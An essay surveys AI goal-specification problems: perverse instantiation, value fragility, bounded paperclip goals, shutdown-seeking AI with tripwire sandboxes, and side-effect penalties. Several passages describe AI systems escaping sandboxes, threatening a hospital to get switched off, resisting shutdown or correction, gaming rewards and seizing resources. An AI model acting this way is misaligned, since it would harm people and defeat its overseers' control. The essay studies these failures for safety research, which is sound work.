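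In each case the AI intervenes at the latest point in the chain that the wording allows. A fourth wish could ask for people to be happy because their lives are going well, but somebody would then have to specify what makes a life go well, and the wish would no longer be simple. Bostrom adds that the AI might understand exactly what the programmers meant, but its goal would still be to make people happy rather than to do what the programmers meant.

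Wolf-Brenner objects that the problem is vague goals. "Make us smile" doesn't specify what counts as a smile or whether to maximise the number, length or intensity of smiles. It also doesn't define "us", so the result might be many smiling corpses. He compares the AI to someone who makes a ham sandwich for a guest without knowing that the guest is a vegetarian. His point about who is to blame is fair, but the AI would still leave the wisher with a frozen face.

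He also shows that a clear goal is not enough, even when nobody misunderstands it. In one experiment, AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world, and the hiders learned to build shelters. The seekers then learned to use a quirk in how the simulation handled movement to surf on top of crates and get over the walls.

The happiness wish is especially hard to patch because, as Wolf-Brenner points out, people value AI for its unforeseen solutions. A new drug for depression would be an unforeseen way of making people happy, and it would work directly on the brain, as the electrodes do. If the programmers banned all direct effects on the brain, they would lose the drug too. To ban only the electrodes, they would need to say why the drug improves a life and the electrodes do not.

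### Goals from moral philosophy

Philosophers' theories of the good are a natural place to look for a better goal. Muehlhauser and Helm considered what their Golem Genie might do with several of them.

| Goal | What the genie might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience it can have |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
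| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground |
| Obey a set of rules | Get round the rules, or meet a case in which every option breaks one |
| Follow principles learned from example cases | Apply a wrong principle that happened to fit the examples |

What a genie would do to maximise pleasure depends on how its programmers define pleasure. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, not a sensation itself. A genie that maximised this gloss in humans could add it to everything they feel, or rebuild their brains so that lying still was ecstasy. If the definition covered any reward signal, including those in computers, the genie could build trillions of simple minds that each increased a reward number as far as possible.

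Satisfying desires seems more respectful, since people get what they want and not just a feeling. But one person's preferences can contradict each other, and different people's desires can conflict, so no possible world satisfies all of them. Changing the desires would remove both kinds of conflict, so the genie might prefer it to building a utopia. Hibbard's idea of asking people's present selves would block this plan if they objected to the rewiring.

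Muehlhauser and Helm distinguish two ways to give a machine rules. If the rules are separate from the machine's goal, they are obstacles to it, and a powerful machine could delete them from its code or build another machine without them. If a rule such as "do not harm humans" is part of the goal, someone has to define "harm". Defining it as pain in the nervous system raises the same problems as defining pleasure.

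Muehlhauser and Helm's survey uses thought experiments to test only a few moral theories, and leaves out many others, including rule utilitarianism and most virtue theories. They acknowledge that they can't show that every moral theory would produce bad results, but they do show that the simplest candidates can be satisfied in an obvious, easy way that most readers will dislike.

### The consistent hedonist

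Some readers may not mind a world of maximum pleasure. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and hedonistic utilitarians add that people should bring about as much of it as possible. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö as a recent defender of this theory. They reject it because people react badly to imagining a world of maximum pleasure, which suggests that people value other things too.

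A consistent hedonist can accept the imagined world and distrust people's aversion to it. Someone who thinks about the electrodes probably pictures a motionless body, which usually means something is wrong. But the hedonist cares about how the experience feels from the inside, and by assumption it feels better than anything in an ordinary life.

Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence gives the hedonist some support against the bliss loop objection, but it doesn't favour hedonism over its rivals. They cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread, or a bad smell too faint to notice, influenced people's moral judgements. In another, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest happily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. If people's judgements and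 explanations are this unreliable, their horror at the bliss loop may be unreliable too, but so may their intuition that pleasure is good.

Even a hedonist would reject some outcomes that appear to maximise pleasure. A paralysed smile contains no pleasure, and a trillion reward counters may contain none either, if nothing in them feels anything. So a hedonist still needs an exact definition of felt pleasure, and an error in it could produce a universe that is worthless even by hedonist standards.

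If we call a plan perverse when the wisher would reject it after seeing it in full, then the bliss loop isn't perverse for a hedonist who wishes for it. It would be perverse for Hibbard, who hopes that people will use superintelligent machines for scientific discovery rather than pursue "a hedonistic dead end". A wish to make "us" happy also affects everyone, including people who would refuse the electrodes.

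### Leaving out boredom

Someone who isn't a hedonist could name several goods, but would then have to decide how to weigh them. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of a shopper who cares about price, safety, beauty, sustainability and much else. Even with only 24 criteria, someone would have to score each product on all of them. They would also have to decide whether sustainability matters one and a half times as much as safety or three times as much, and whether to add up the scores or combine them some other way.

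Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the stronger claim that leaving a single value off an otherwise complete list can destroy almost everything of worth. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no desire to avoid repetition might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can be lost through one omission. Suppose the future has room for a million experiences. The best possible experience is worth 10, and a million different experiences would average 8. People think that a repeat adds nothing. A machine that doesn't account for boredom gives every repeat its full value, so it scores a million copies of the best experience at 10 million and the varied future at 8 million, and chooses the copies. People would value the copies at only 10 in total, compared with 8 million for the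 varied future.

In a later passage that the IEET summary quotes, Yudkowsky compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to him. He claims only that several omissions are fatal, not that all are. His other examples are contact with reality, without which people might spend their lives in a pleasant simulation, and consciousness, without which there might be nobody to enjoy the future.

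### How fragile is value?

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, questioned this argument in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She pointed out that its examples all involve someone writing down a list of values and forgetting one. People can't write a good description of a human face either, and might forget to mention nostrils. But a system that learns from photographs can generate faces that look right most of the time, and its errors tend to be slight. A system that learned human values from many examples might likewise get everything roughly right instead of missing boredom altogether. Heylighen similarly argues that language models absorb human values from text without anyone having to list them.

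We can test this by adjusting the boredom example. Suppose the machine has learned about boredom imperfectly and gives each repeat half the value of the original, when the right value is zero.

| Value the machine gives a repeat | Best single experience | Score for a million copies | Score for the varied future | Worth to people of the future it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 million | 8 million | 10 |
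| 50% | 10 | about 5 million | 8 million | 8 million |
| 50% | 20 | about 10 million | 8 million | 20 |

In the second row, the machine is badly wrong about boredom but still makes the right choice, so people lose nothing. This supports Grace's view. In the third row, the machine makes the same error, but it has found a way to produce an experience worth 20 while the average of the varied future stays at 8, so it chooses the copies. Making an optimiser stronger can therefore turn a harmless error into a disastrous one.

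The main reply to Grace's comparison with faces follows the same logic. A system that generates faces produces typical examples, close to the photographs it learned from, but an optimiser looks for the most extreme example, and the image that a face detector scores highest may look nothing like a face. Similarly, learned values could be accurate in all ordinary situations and still be wrong in the extraordinary ones that a powerful machine would seek out. How much this matters depends on whether the machine is designed to maximise its learned values.

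A reviewer of the debate observed that fragility is a measure of sensitivity, so whether value is fragile depends on the kind of error and on what happens between the error and the final outcome. Omitting a value and misjudging its weight are different errors, as the table shows. The fragility argument can also lead to an implausible conclusion. If any small difference in values were enough to ruin the future, a future run by one kind and thoughtful person would be nearly worthless to another whose values differed slightly. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has to accept that some small differences are harmless.

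Grace also questioned the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first set of values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can notice and correct errors, so Wiener's condition that nobody can step in doesn't hold. The result then depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain power.

Her argument does little to support "make us happy", however, because she is defending a system that has learned many values at once, each slightly wrong. A wish for happiness alone leaves out boredom, truth, friendship and everything else. The theorem on omitted goods gives good reason to expect that an optimiser strong enough to replace those things with electrodes will do so.

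## "Make one paperclip, then shut down": goals that are easy to satisfy

Perhaps the way to make a wish safe is to ask for very little. A machine told to make one paperclip is finished once the paperclip exists, so it would seem to have no reason to rebuild anyone's brain or seize anyone's resources. A wish for happiness can never be completed in this way, because a powerful machine can always produce more happiness.

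### The Friendly AI Game

In 2011, readers of the forum LessWrong tried out this idea and many others in *The Friendly AI Game*. Players posted a utility function for a superhuman AI, stated as exactly as they could, and other players explained how an AI with that function would do something terrible. The game grew out of a London meet-up where someone suggested an AI that cares only about one small area, and someone else pointed out that it would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area.

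The organiser hoped the game would be fun, convince people that the problem is hard, and perhaps even turn up a good idea. But the rules included a warning that an entry could still be unsafe even if nobody could refute it.

One player suggested putting the AI in a sandbox, a simulated universe, and making the AI certain that nothing exists outside it. The designers would reward the AI for writing the answer to a precise question at a chosen spot in the simulation, then stop the simulation and read the answer. Critics replied that the AI might still break out through a flaw in the simulation, believing that it was only exploiting an odd feature of its own physics. It might also build other AIs in the sandbox that didn't share its false belief. Players found patches for some of these problems. For instance, the computer could calculate every step twice and halt if the results disagreed, in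 case a cosmic ray had corrupted one of them. But one critic doubted that the AI would be much use, since without information about the real world it could prove theorems but couldn't translate a book into Finnish.

Another entry was an AI whose only goal is to give correct answers to yes-or-no questions. To answer a hard one, it might convert the Solar System into computer hardware. If its goal is to give as many correct answers as possible, it could change people so that they ask easy questions as fast as they can. One player imagined a population bred to the brink of starvation, with a quasi-religious duty to ask the machine very simple questions five times a day.

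A third player gave the AI a goal that an escaped AI could reach easily. The AI's score is a 32-bit integer, so it has a fixed maximum. A device hidden in the sandbox sets the score to this maximum and then halts the simulation. The designer leaves clear instructions outside the sandbox for finding the device. An AI that escapes would read them and go back in to use the device, since nothing it could do outside would score higher.

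Critics objected that the AI would spend all its time searching for the device instead of working. The player answered that completing a set task could also earn the maximum, and that the device could be very hard to find from inside. The escape itself could still be dangerous, because the easiest way out might happen to start a war. The AI might also build a second AI to help with the search, and that one might escape without any interest in the points.

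Other entries, such as "don't do anything your designer wouldn't approve of", relied on a person's judgement instead of an easy goal.

### What a refutation proves

A later critic of such games argued that people draw too strong a conclusion from them. Usually someone proposes a goal, someone else finds a way it could lead to disaster, and after a few rounds they decide that the exercise is hopeless. Giving up is reasonable only if the chance of disaster stays high no matter how many patches the proposer adds. If one patch lowers it from 99% to 90% and the next to 80%, the players are debugging the goal and should continue.

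The critic thought that some simple patches would greatly lower the risk of a takeover, because every AI has limits. An AI that must finish within a year can't spend twenty years secretly gathering strength. One that gets no points if its actions cause a single death would have to subdue everyone on Earth without a fatal accident. The critic also argued that a bounded goal, which gives no extra credit beyond a fixed amount, removes the motive for a takeover. An AI that has to make one paperclip and is next to a paperclip machine has no reason to conquer the world first, and anyone who wants more paperclips can run it again.

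One reply was that patches tend to fail together. If two walls each stop half of all intruders, and do so for unrelated reasons, a quarter should get past both. But an intruder with a long enough ladder gets over both walls. Since the same people think up all the patches, one trick none of them has thought of may defeat the whole set. Another reply was that strict limits make an AI less useful. For example, an AI that ignores everything after the next minute will be poor at long-term planning.

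The critic is right that a series of refuted goals doesn't prove that all goals fail. But making conquest harder only protects people from AIs below some level of ability, so it can't make a wish safe to give to a much stronger AI. Removing the motive for conquest doesn't have this limitation, because an AI that could easily conquer the world would still leave it alone if it had nothing to gain.

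### The leftover probability

The standard answer is that the AI nearly always has a little to gain by continuing to act. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even after it has apparently made them, it can devote more resources to making sure that it has. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, at people's expense.

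The same argument came up in the Friendly AI Game, when a player proposed an AI that deposits $100 in a bank account and then shuts down. A critic replied that even if the AI could do this with 99.9% probability by ordinary means, it might add another 0.099% by starting a nuclear war to distract anyone who could interfere.

Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if at least one paperclip exists and 0 if none does. Its expected utility is then the probability that a paperclip exists. It has just made one, but its camera or memory could be faulty, so it puts that probability at 0.999. Checking would raise that probability because the AI could make another paperclip if the first were missing. The figures below are invented, and the last column subtracts 0.0001 for each unit of effort.

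| Plan | Effort | Probability of a paperclip | Score when effort has a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down now | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Check, and replace it if missing | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| Make a thousand more | 100 | 0.999999 | 0.989999 |
| Cover a country with factories and sensors | 1,000,000 | 0.999999999 | about −99 |

An AI that cares only about the probability of success gains 0.0009 by checking, so it checks, however much that harms anyone else. For the same reason, it then covers the country with factories. The factories raise the probability by less than one in a million, but nothing in its utility function counts against building them.

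The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behaviour entrenchment. They trace it to the assumptions that the AI maximises expected utility, never treats a fact about the world as completely certain, and values only meeting or exceeding its target. Such an AI will take any action that raises its probability of success, and it will eventually compete with people for resources.

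Some goals give the AI less room to do so. If the target is exactly one paperclip, making spares lowers the chance of success, although the AI can still keep recounting. A deadline may work better. If the paperclip has to exist in December, nothing the AI does in January can change whether it did. Goldstein and Robinson note that even with a deadline, the AI might continue if it is unsure what time it is.

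### A price on effort, or a lower target

The third assumption fails if the AI's goal also penalizes effort. In the last column of the table, the best plan is to check once and then stop. Even a tiny penalty is enough, because each further precaution helps less than the one before but takes no less effort.

In one entry in the Friendly AI Game, the AI had to make one reasonably good cheesecake, as judged by a person, while using as few resources as possible and breaking no property laws. It gained nothing by making more cakes or a better one. A critic suggested that the AI might engineer a virus to make the judge like a bad cake, and that the virus might later kill everyone. The player replied that the virus would have to take fewer resources than the AI would save by making a bad cheesecake instead of a good one, work within about an hour, and go unnoticed by the courts for a year. A second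 critic complained that such an AI was little more than an "intelligent rock". The player answered that the goal was meant to be minor, and that making a cheesecake is not trivial for a machine.

This approach is weak because it penalises only what somebody has decided to count as effort. Suppose the paperclip AI can release a self-copying program that takes over the world's factories. This takes only half a unit of the AI's own effort and raises the probability to 0.9999999. The plan scores about 0.99995, so it beats checking once. To rule it out, the penalty would have to include the harm to everyone else, and someone would have to define harm or find a way to penalise side effects in general.

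Lowering the target removes the first assumption instead. If the wish is to make a paperclip with a probability of at least 0.99, all four plans in the table are good enough. The AI then has no reason either to build the factories or to avoid building them, so it needs a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. If the rule is to take the plan that needs the least effort, the AI shuts down straight away.

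That works for a paperclip because the easiest plan is harmless, but this isn't true of every small goal. The player who proposed the $100 deposit expected the AI to hack a bank or steal someone's card details, and saw this as a reason it wouldn't need to start a nuclear war. A bounded goal can make a huge disaster unnecessary and still leave an ordinary crime as the easiest plan. A harder goal, such as curing a disease, may have no plan that is both easy and harmless.

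Adding "then shut down" to "make one paperclip" doesn't by itself solve the problem of leftover doubt, because an AI that must succeed before it shuts down still has a reason to make sure it has succeeded. In the $100 proposal, the player tried giving shutdown infinite utility once the money was in the account. But then every plan with any chance of success has infinite expected utility, so the calculation can't rank those plans.

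### Shutdown as the only goal

Goldstein and Robinson drop the paperclip and give their AI one final goal, to be shut down. People arrange its surroundings so that it normally has to do something useful first.

This reverses the usual worry about AI and off-switches, which is that a machine with almost any task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up that worry as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how broadly this reasoning applies. An AI may have many final goals at once, and what helps with one may not help with the whole set. For instance, an AI that wants both to fetch coffee and to respect its owner's decisions could disable the switch to get the coffee, but it would then fail to respect its owner's decisions.

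Even so, it is hard to design an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when that means giving up something else they value. Roughly, if an agent values a long run and a short run exactly equally, a slight improvement to either one will make the agent prefer it. Goldstein and Robinson give up on this balance and deliberately choose an agent that prefers the short run. Zhang (2023), in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, made a similar proposal, named after creatures in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that find existence painful and vanish once they have completed a task.

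The AI would be useless if it could shut down at once, so Goldstein and Robinson put it in what they call an unfriendly environment. If its designers fear it will learn to hack, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe in return for completed tasks. The AI then does the tasks unless it can break the code, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down. If they fear it will get onto the internet, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website. They can also command it not to shut down, so that it reaches its goal only if it learns to disobey.

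They claim three benefits. The first is that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use below some threshold, and train an AI by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. Another method, from Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter (2016), is to make every reward negative. If the AI loses one point for each step and none while off, a run of two steps scores −2 and a run of ten scores −10, so it does best by stopping early. In a discussion of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a defender of the idea added that wanting to shut down must be a fairly simple goal, because designers who try to make an AI neutral about its off-switch often accidentally make one that wants to shut down.

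The second benefit is that the AI is unlikely to entrench, because it can't do anything more once it has shut down. An AI that has only made its paperclips can keep working to make sure it succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson also borrow an argument from Descartes. An AI could wrongly believe that it had made a thousand paperclips, but it could hardly make the same mistake about having ceased to exist.

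The third benefit, which Goldstein and Robinson think may be the biggest, is that the goal works as a tripwire. The AI's owners don't have to watch constantly for signs that it has learned to hack, because if it does, it will shut itself down and they will notice. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that this gives the AI a reason to acquire dangerous abilities, but they reply that such abilities are useful for almost any goal, so other AIs would probably want them just as much, and a shutdown-seeking AI would use them only to switch itself off.

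### What could still go wrong

Even "shut down" can have a literal interpretation that nobody wants. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with many people. An AI that regarded every copy and every similar system as part of itself might try to destroy the whole world.

Training could also produce a slightly different goal from the one intended. An AI rewarded for pressing its shutdown button might come to care about pressing the button itself, and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, where an AI that learns to value the steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself may stay on to keep taking those steps.

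Shutting down doesn't remove all doubt either, because the AI can still be uncertain beforehand. If its goal is to stay off permanently, it might estimate a 1% risk that someone will switch it on again. Disabling everyone who could restart it might then raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, just as checking did for the paperclip. If its goal is only a temporary shutdown and it has other plans for afterwards, it has a reason to set up defences before it shuts down.

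Goldstein and Robinson discuss an AI that worries its attempt might fail and considers disempowering humanity before it tries. They reply that people might stop it, and that making a reasonable attempt would be more reliable. People who saw what it was doing could also let it shut down. This argument is persuasive for an AI that people could stop, but much less so for one that could overpower them with little risk. It may be better to leave the restart out of the goal, so that the AI succeeds fully as soon as it shuts down once.

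They also consider whether the AI might build other AIs to help it earn its shutdown. They expect it to worry as much as people do about creating something dangerous, and so to give its helpers a shutdown goal too. This reply seems weak, because the AI only needs helpers that don't interfere with its own shutdown and has no reason to care what they do afterward. One reader of an early draft imagined an AI that builds a research assistant in exchange for the button and keeps the assistant under control just long enough for it to pass inspection. Once the AI has shut down, the assistant starts pursuing its own goals.

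The tasks bring back an older problem. The AI cares only whether somebody opens the safe, so a convincing imitation of good work would serve its goal just as well as good work. The wish for shutdown is short, but much of its usefulness has to come from the people who set the tasks and judge the results.

### Misbehaving in order to be switched off

Nate Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking AI in 2015 because they expected it to manipulate people into switching it off. An AI due to be shut down after a year of work on batteries has a reason to threaten a hospital if the threat would get it switched off in five minutes.

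Goldstein and Robinson see this as a fault in the AI's environment that designers can correct. In their example, an AI that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones to get itself turned off. Its owners lose some pictures, but nothing dangerous is left running, and they can design the next version so that the AI gains less from misbehaving. One way is to shut it down slowly, cutting its computing power until it can't continue to manipulate anyone but not switching it off completely. An AI that wants to be off soon would do better to work on batteries for a year than to make a threat that leaves it in this state for two.

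They argue that the objection would be decisive only if nobody could design an environment that works, which sets a rather high bar for critics. A slow shutdown stops the AI from doing anything new, but it doesn't stop what the AI has already set in motion. If the AI has arranged for the hospital's power to stay off until its own last processor stops, its owners must either give in or accept the harm. The picture example assumes that the first misbehaviour is mild enough to learn from, but an AI looking for the surest way to be switched off may choose something much worse.

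Readers of the draft disagreed about whether a shutdown-seeking AI's ability to make threats makes it more dangerous than other AIs. An AI that wants a staple factory can also make threats, but people can respond by switching it off, which it wants to avoid. Switching off a shutdown-seeking AI gives it what it wants. But giving in also ends its threats, while an AI that has won one factory can threaten people again to get another. One reader thought that people should promise to switch off a shutdown-seeking AI at the first plausible threat. They would lose its work, but they would have a strong reason to build a better version.

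If the AI shuts down too often to be useful, companies may prefer a riskier design. To avoid this, Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving AIs a shutdown goal only during development, then using the tested process to build AIs with other goals. They admit that the AIs people use would then have no tripwire. They also concede that an AI with a shutdown goal might resist attempts to remove that goal, so it would accept being switched off but not correction in general.

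Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) presents the idea again as "Meeseeks alignment" and warns about tasks that are too hard to complete. In the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, a group of Meeseeks can't take two strokes off a man's golf game, so they decide to kill him, reasoning that this would take off all his strokes.

### Shutdown as a safety valve

The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) gives the most detailed recent version in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. He proposes that an AI's primary goal be to shut down, with useful work as a secondary goal in case it fails to do so. Developers can then apply any other safety method to the secondary goal and keep shutdown as a backup.

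Conitzer's AI runs inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as its designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weaker, and an AI that breaks out of it can reach a simple, reliable shutdown button. For each dangerous ability the AI might gain, the designers try to provide an easy way out of the inner sandbox. For example, if a single visit to a certain public website opens the inner sandbox, an AI that gains unrestricted internet access can visit the site and shut down at once. If the designers fear that the AI will learn to manipulate people, they can set puzzles about what people think and feel that are easier than manipulation, and give the AI access to the button when it solves one.

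Conitzer defines the primary goal as pressing the button and thereby shutting down. This excludes pressing a disconnected button or blowing up the world to get switched off. The AI should also do it quickly and with little effect on anything else, but he acknowledges that this is hard to specify.

The AI might waste its time trying to escape, but Conitzer expects that designers can arrange things so that a sensible AI soon gives up and gets on with its work. People might also come to depend on an AI that solves one of the puzzles years later, so he prefers puzzles that an AI will either solve immediately or never solve. He also worries that an AI might delay its own shutdown to help similar AIs shut down, reasoning that they would then probably do the same for it. He says it "might suffice" to specify shutdown without help from other AIs.

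Conitzer also gives an informal proof that nobody would create a dangerous AI if four conditions hold. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI whose ability falls between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That AI must choose to escape and press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones.

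Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at 80 on some scale of hacking ability, and that 60 is enough to reach the button. Developers who build an AI at 50 and then one at 65 will see the second one shut down and can stop there. If they jump from 50 to 85, they get no warning. Real abilities don't lie on a single scale, so the designers would need to anticipate every dangerous one. Conitzer calls his assumptions "rather strong" and uses the proof mainly to show how much has to go right.

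The last condition fits badly with Goldstein and Robinson's plan to learn from each unwanted shutdown and try again. When the AI at 65 switches itself off, its owners lose a product that was nearly good enough to sell, and the obvious fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer accepts that this could be reasonable if the owners first learn something that makes it safe to continue. But if they raise the requirement for reaching the button from 60 to 75 and later to 90, an AI at 85 will be dangerous and unable to shut itself down.

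## "Do the task and change little else": limits on side effects and on optimisation

An AI can make a paperclip without disturbing much. Yudkowsky's test case for a more ambitious wish is to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells but not of molecules, and then do nothing else. Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell today, so an AI would have to be very capable to do it and would probably need to invent new technology.

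The hard part is specifying "nothing else". *Identify goal concept*, a page from the alignment reference site Arbital, separates the problem of getting an AI to bring a real strawberry, rather than a fake that looks the same on a webcam, from the problem of identifying every harmful effect that people might care about. The programmers can show the AI some strawberries, and a biologist can check the copies under a microscope. But the programmers can't show it an example of "nothing else" in the same way, because the AI can't do the task without changing something. It has to get atoms from somewhere, and its machines use power and give off heat.

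One critic of the test complained that it doesn't define where the boundary lies. A defender replied that people could fill a room, or a football stadium if necessary, with everything the AI needs, and require it to make no large changes outside. This helps, but heat, air and information would still escape the stadium, so someone has to decide which changes outside are too large.

Another critic pointed out that an AI that cared about human life would fail the test, because passing would require it to let people die whom it might have saved. That seems right, and it shows how this wish differs from a wish for good outcomes. An AI could pass without caring about anyone, as long as it left people alone.

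### A price on change

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested that designers who ask for a task usually want the agent to do it with as few side effects as possible. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world may reflect what people prefer. Many side effects, such as knocking over furniture, are bad for the same reason whatever the task, so a single general penalty might replace a long list of separate fixes. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoped that limiting an AI's impact would make many otherwise unsafe goals safe, even for a very powerful AI.

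The usual form of the penalty is

score = task reward − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline state).

The baseline is a reference state of the world, *d* measures how far the current state deviates from it, and the weight *β* sets how much that deviation matters relative to the task.

Simply counting the things that have changed is a poor choice for *d*, because moving a box across the floor then costs as much as wedging it in a corner for good. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured lost options instead:

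*d* = the average, over all possible states *s*, of max(*R*(baseline → *s*) − *R*(current → *s*), 0).

Here *R*(*x* → *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. In another version, it shrinks by 1% for each step needed, so it is about 0.90 for a state ten steps away.

One of their examples is an agent that has to get across a room as fast as possible, with a vase in the way. Suppose the room has ten places to stand and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 possible states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 20, since it could always break the vase later. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only ten, so the deviation is 0.5. The robot earns 10 points for crossing and loses 1 for each step, and it pays the penalty once, on arrival. (The figures are invented.)

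| Route | Steps | Task reward | Deviation | Score with a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Round the vase | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase to save two steps. Any weight above 4 makes it go round.

The penalty also has to permit changes that the task requires, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. If the omelette earns 50 points and breaking the eggs also has a deviation of 0.5, the robot still makes the omelette at any weight below 100. The measure treats eggs and vases alike, and the robot spares the vase only because it can cross the room another way, whereas it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

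Krakovna and colleagues chose relative reachability partly because a simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability does better, but not by much if every state counts equally. In a room with 100 vases, breaking the first puts half of the states out of reach, and breaking the second raises that to three quarters. After ten, 99.9% are out of reach, so breaking the other 90 adds almost nothing to the penalty. They suggest giving some states more weight than others, and possibly learning the weights from human feedback.

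### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this idea into attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it pays for any change in how well it could:

penalty for action *a* = the average, over the auxiliary goals *i*, of | *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(do nothing) |.

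*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. For the vase, the calculation might look like this:

| Auxiliary goal | If it does nothing | If it breaks the vase | If it steps round the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Get to the window soon | 8 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Collect bits of pottery | 8.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
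| Average change | | 3.57 | 0.03 |

Breaking the vase ruins the flower goal but barely affects the pottery goal, because the robot could always have broken the vase. Stepping round the vase changes very little, so the robot can move about without a large penalty.

The designers don't need to know what is wrong with the task they wrote down. Spilling paint in a factory gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and breaking a machine gets in the way of every goal that needs the machine. Such accidents probably also obstruct the goal the designers should have written down. Turner and colleagues therefore chose the auxiliary goals at random, by giving every state of a small simulated world a random value. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from causing the side effect.

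The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, it would not discourage an agent from hiding to avoid being switched off, since hiding counts as a gain. The formula also discourages the paperclip AI from covering a country with factories, because the factories would be useful for many goals besides paperclips.

### Compared with what?

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it with a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant, where a hungry customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the world no longer matches the baseline, although the agent didn't cause the change. The agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. More generally, an agent with this baseline has a reason to stop people from making lasting changes.

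A better baseline seems to be the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent does not interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of the belt and break. An intact vase is then a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for as long as the vase survives. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. By the same reasoning, a medical robot that had just saved a patient would have reason to let the patient die.

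Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives the penalty for the rescue once, together with the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But some actions have delayed effects. Putting a vase on the belt leaves it intact for now, and by the time it breaks, the breakage has become part of the baseline. To account for such effects, the agent has to simulate and compare what would follow from the action and from doing nothing.

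Even then, this baseline removes good reasons for undoing things along with bad ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. People want the agent to undo the open door but not the rescue of the vase on the belt. According to Lindner and colleagues, the difference is that opening the door was only a means to the task, while the unbroken vase was the purpose of the task. An agent can't make this distinction if its reward covers only lifting the vase off the belt.

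Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if side effects are measured against doing nothing, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee spills in the crash too. Following the road would be a sensible baseline, but then a designer has to work out what counts as sensible for each task.

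### Experiments from 2018 to 2020

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, which are small boards where a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on several of them for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They scored each agent from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour. These are the results for the version of relative reachability that shrinks with distance:

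| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Agent never acted | Agent skipped its last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | 0.8 | 0 | high | high |
| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
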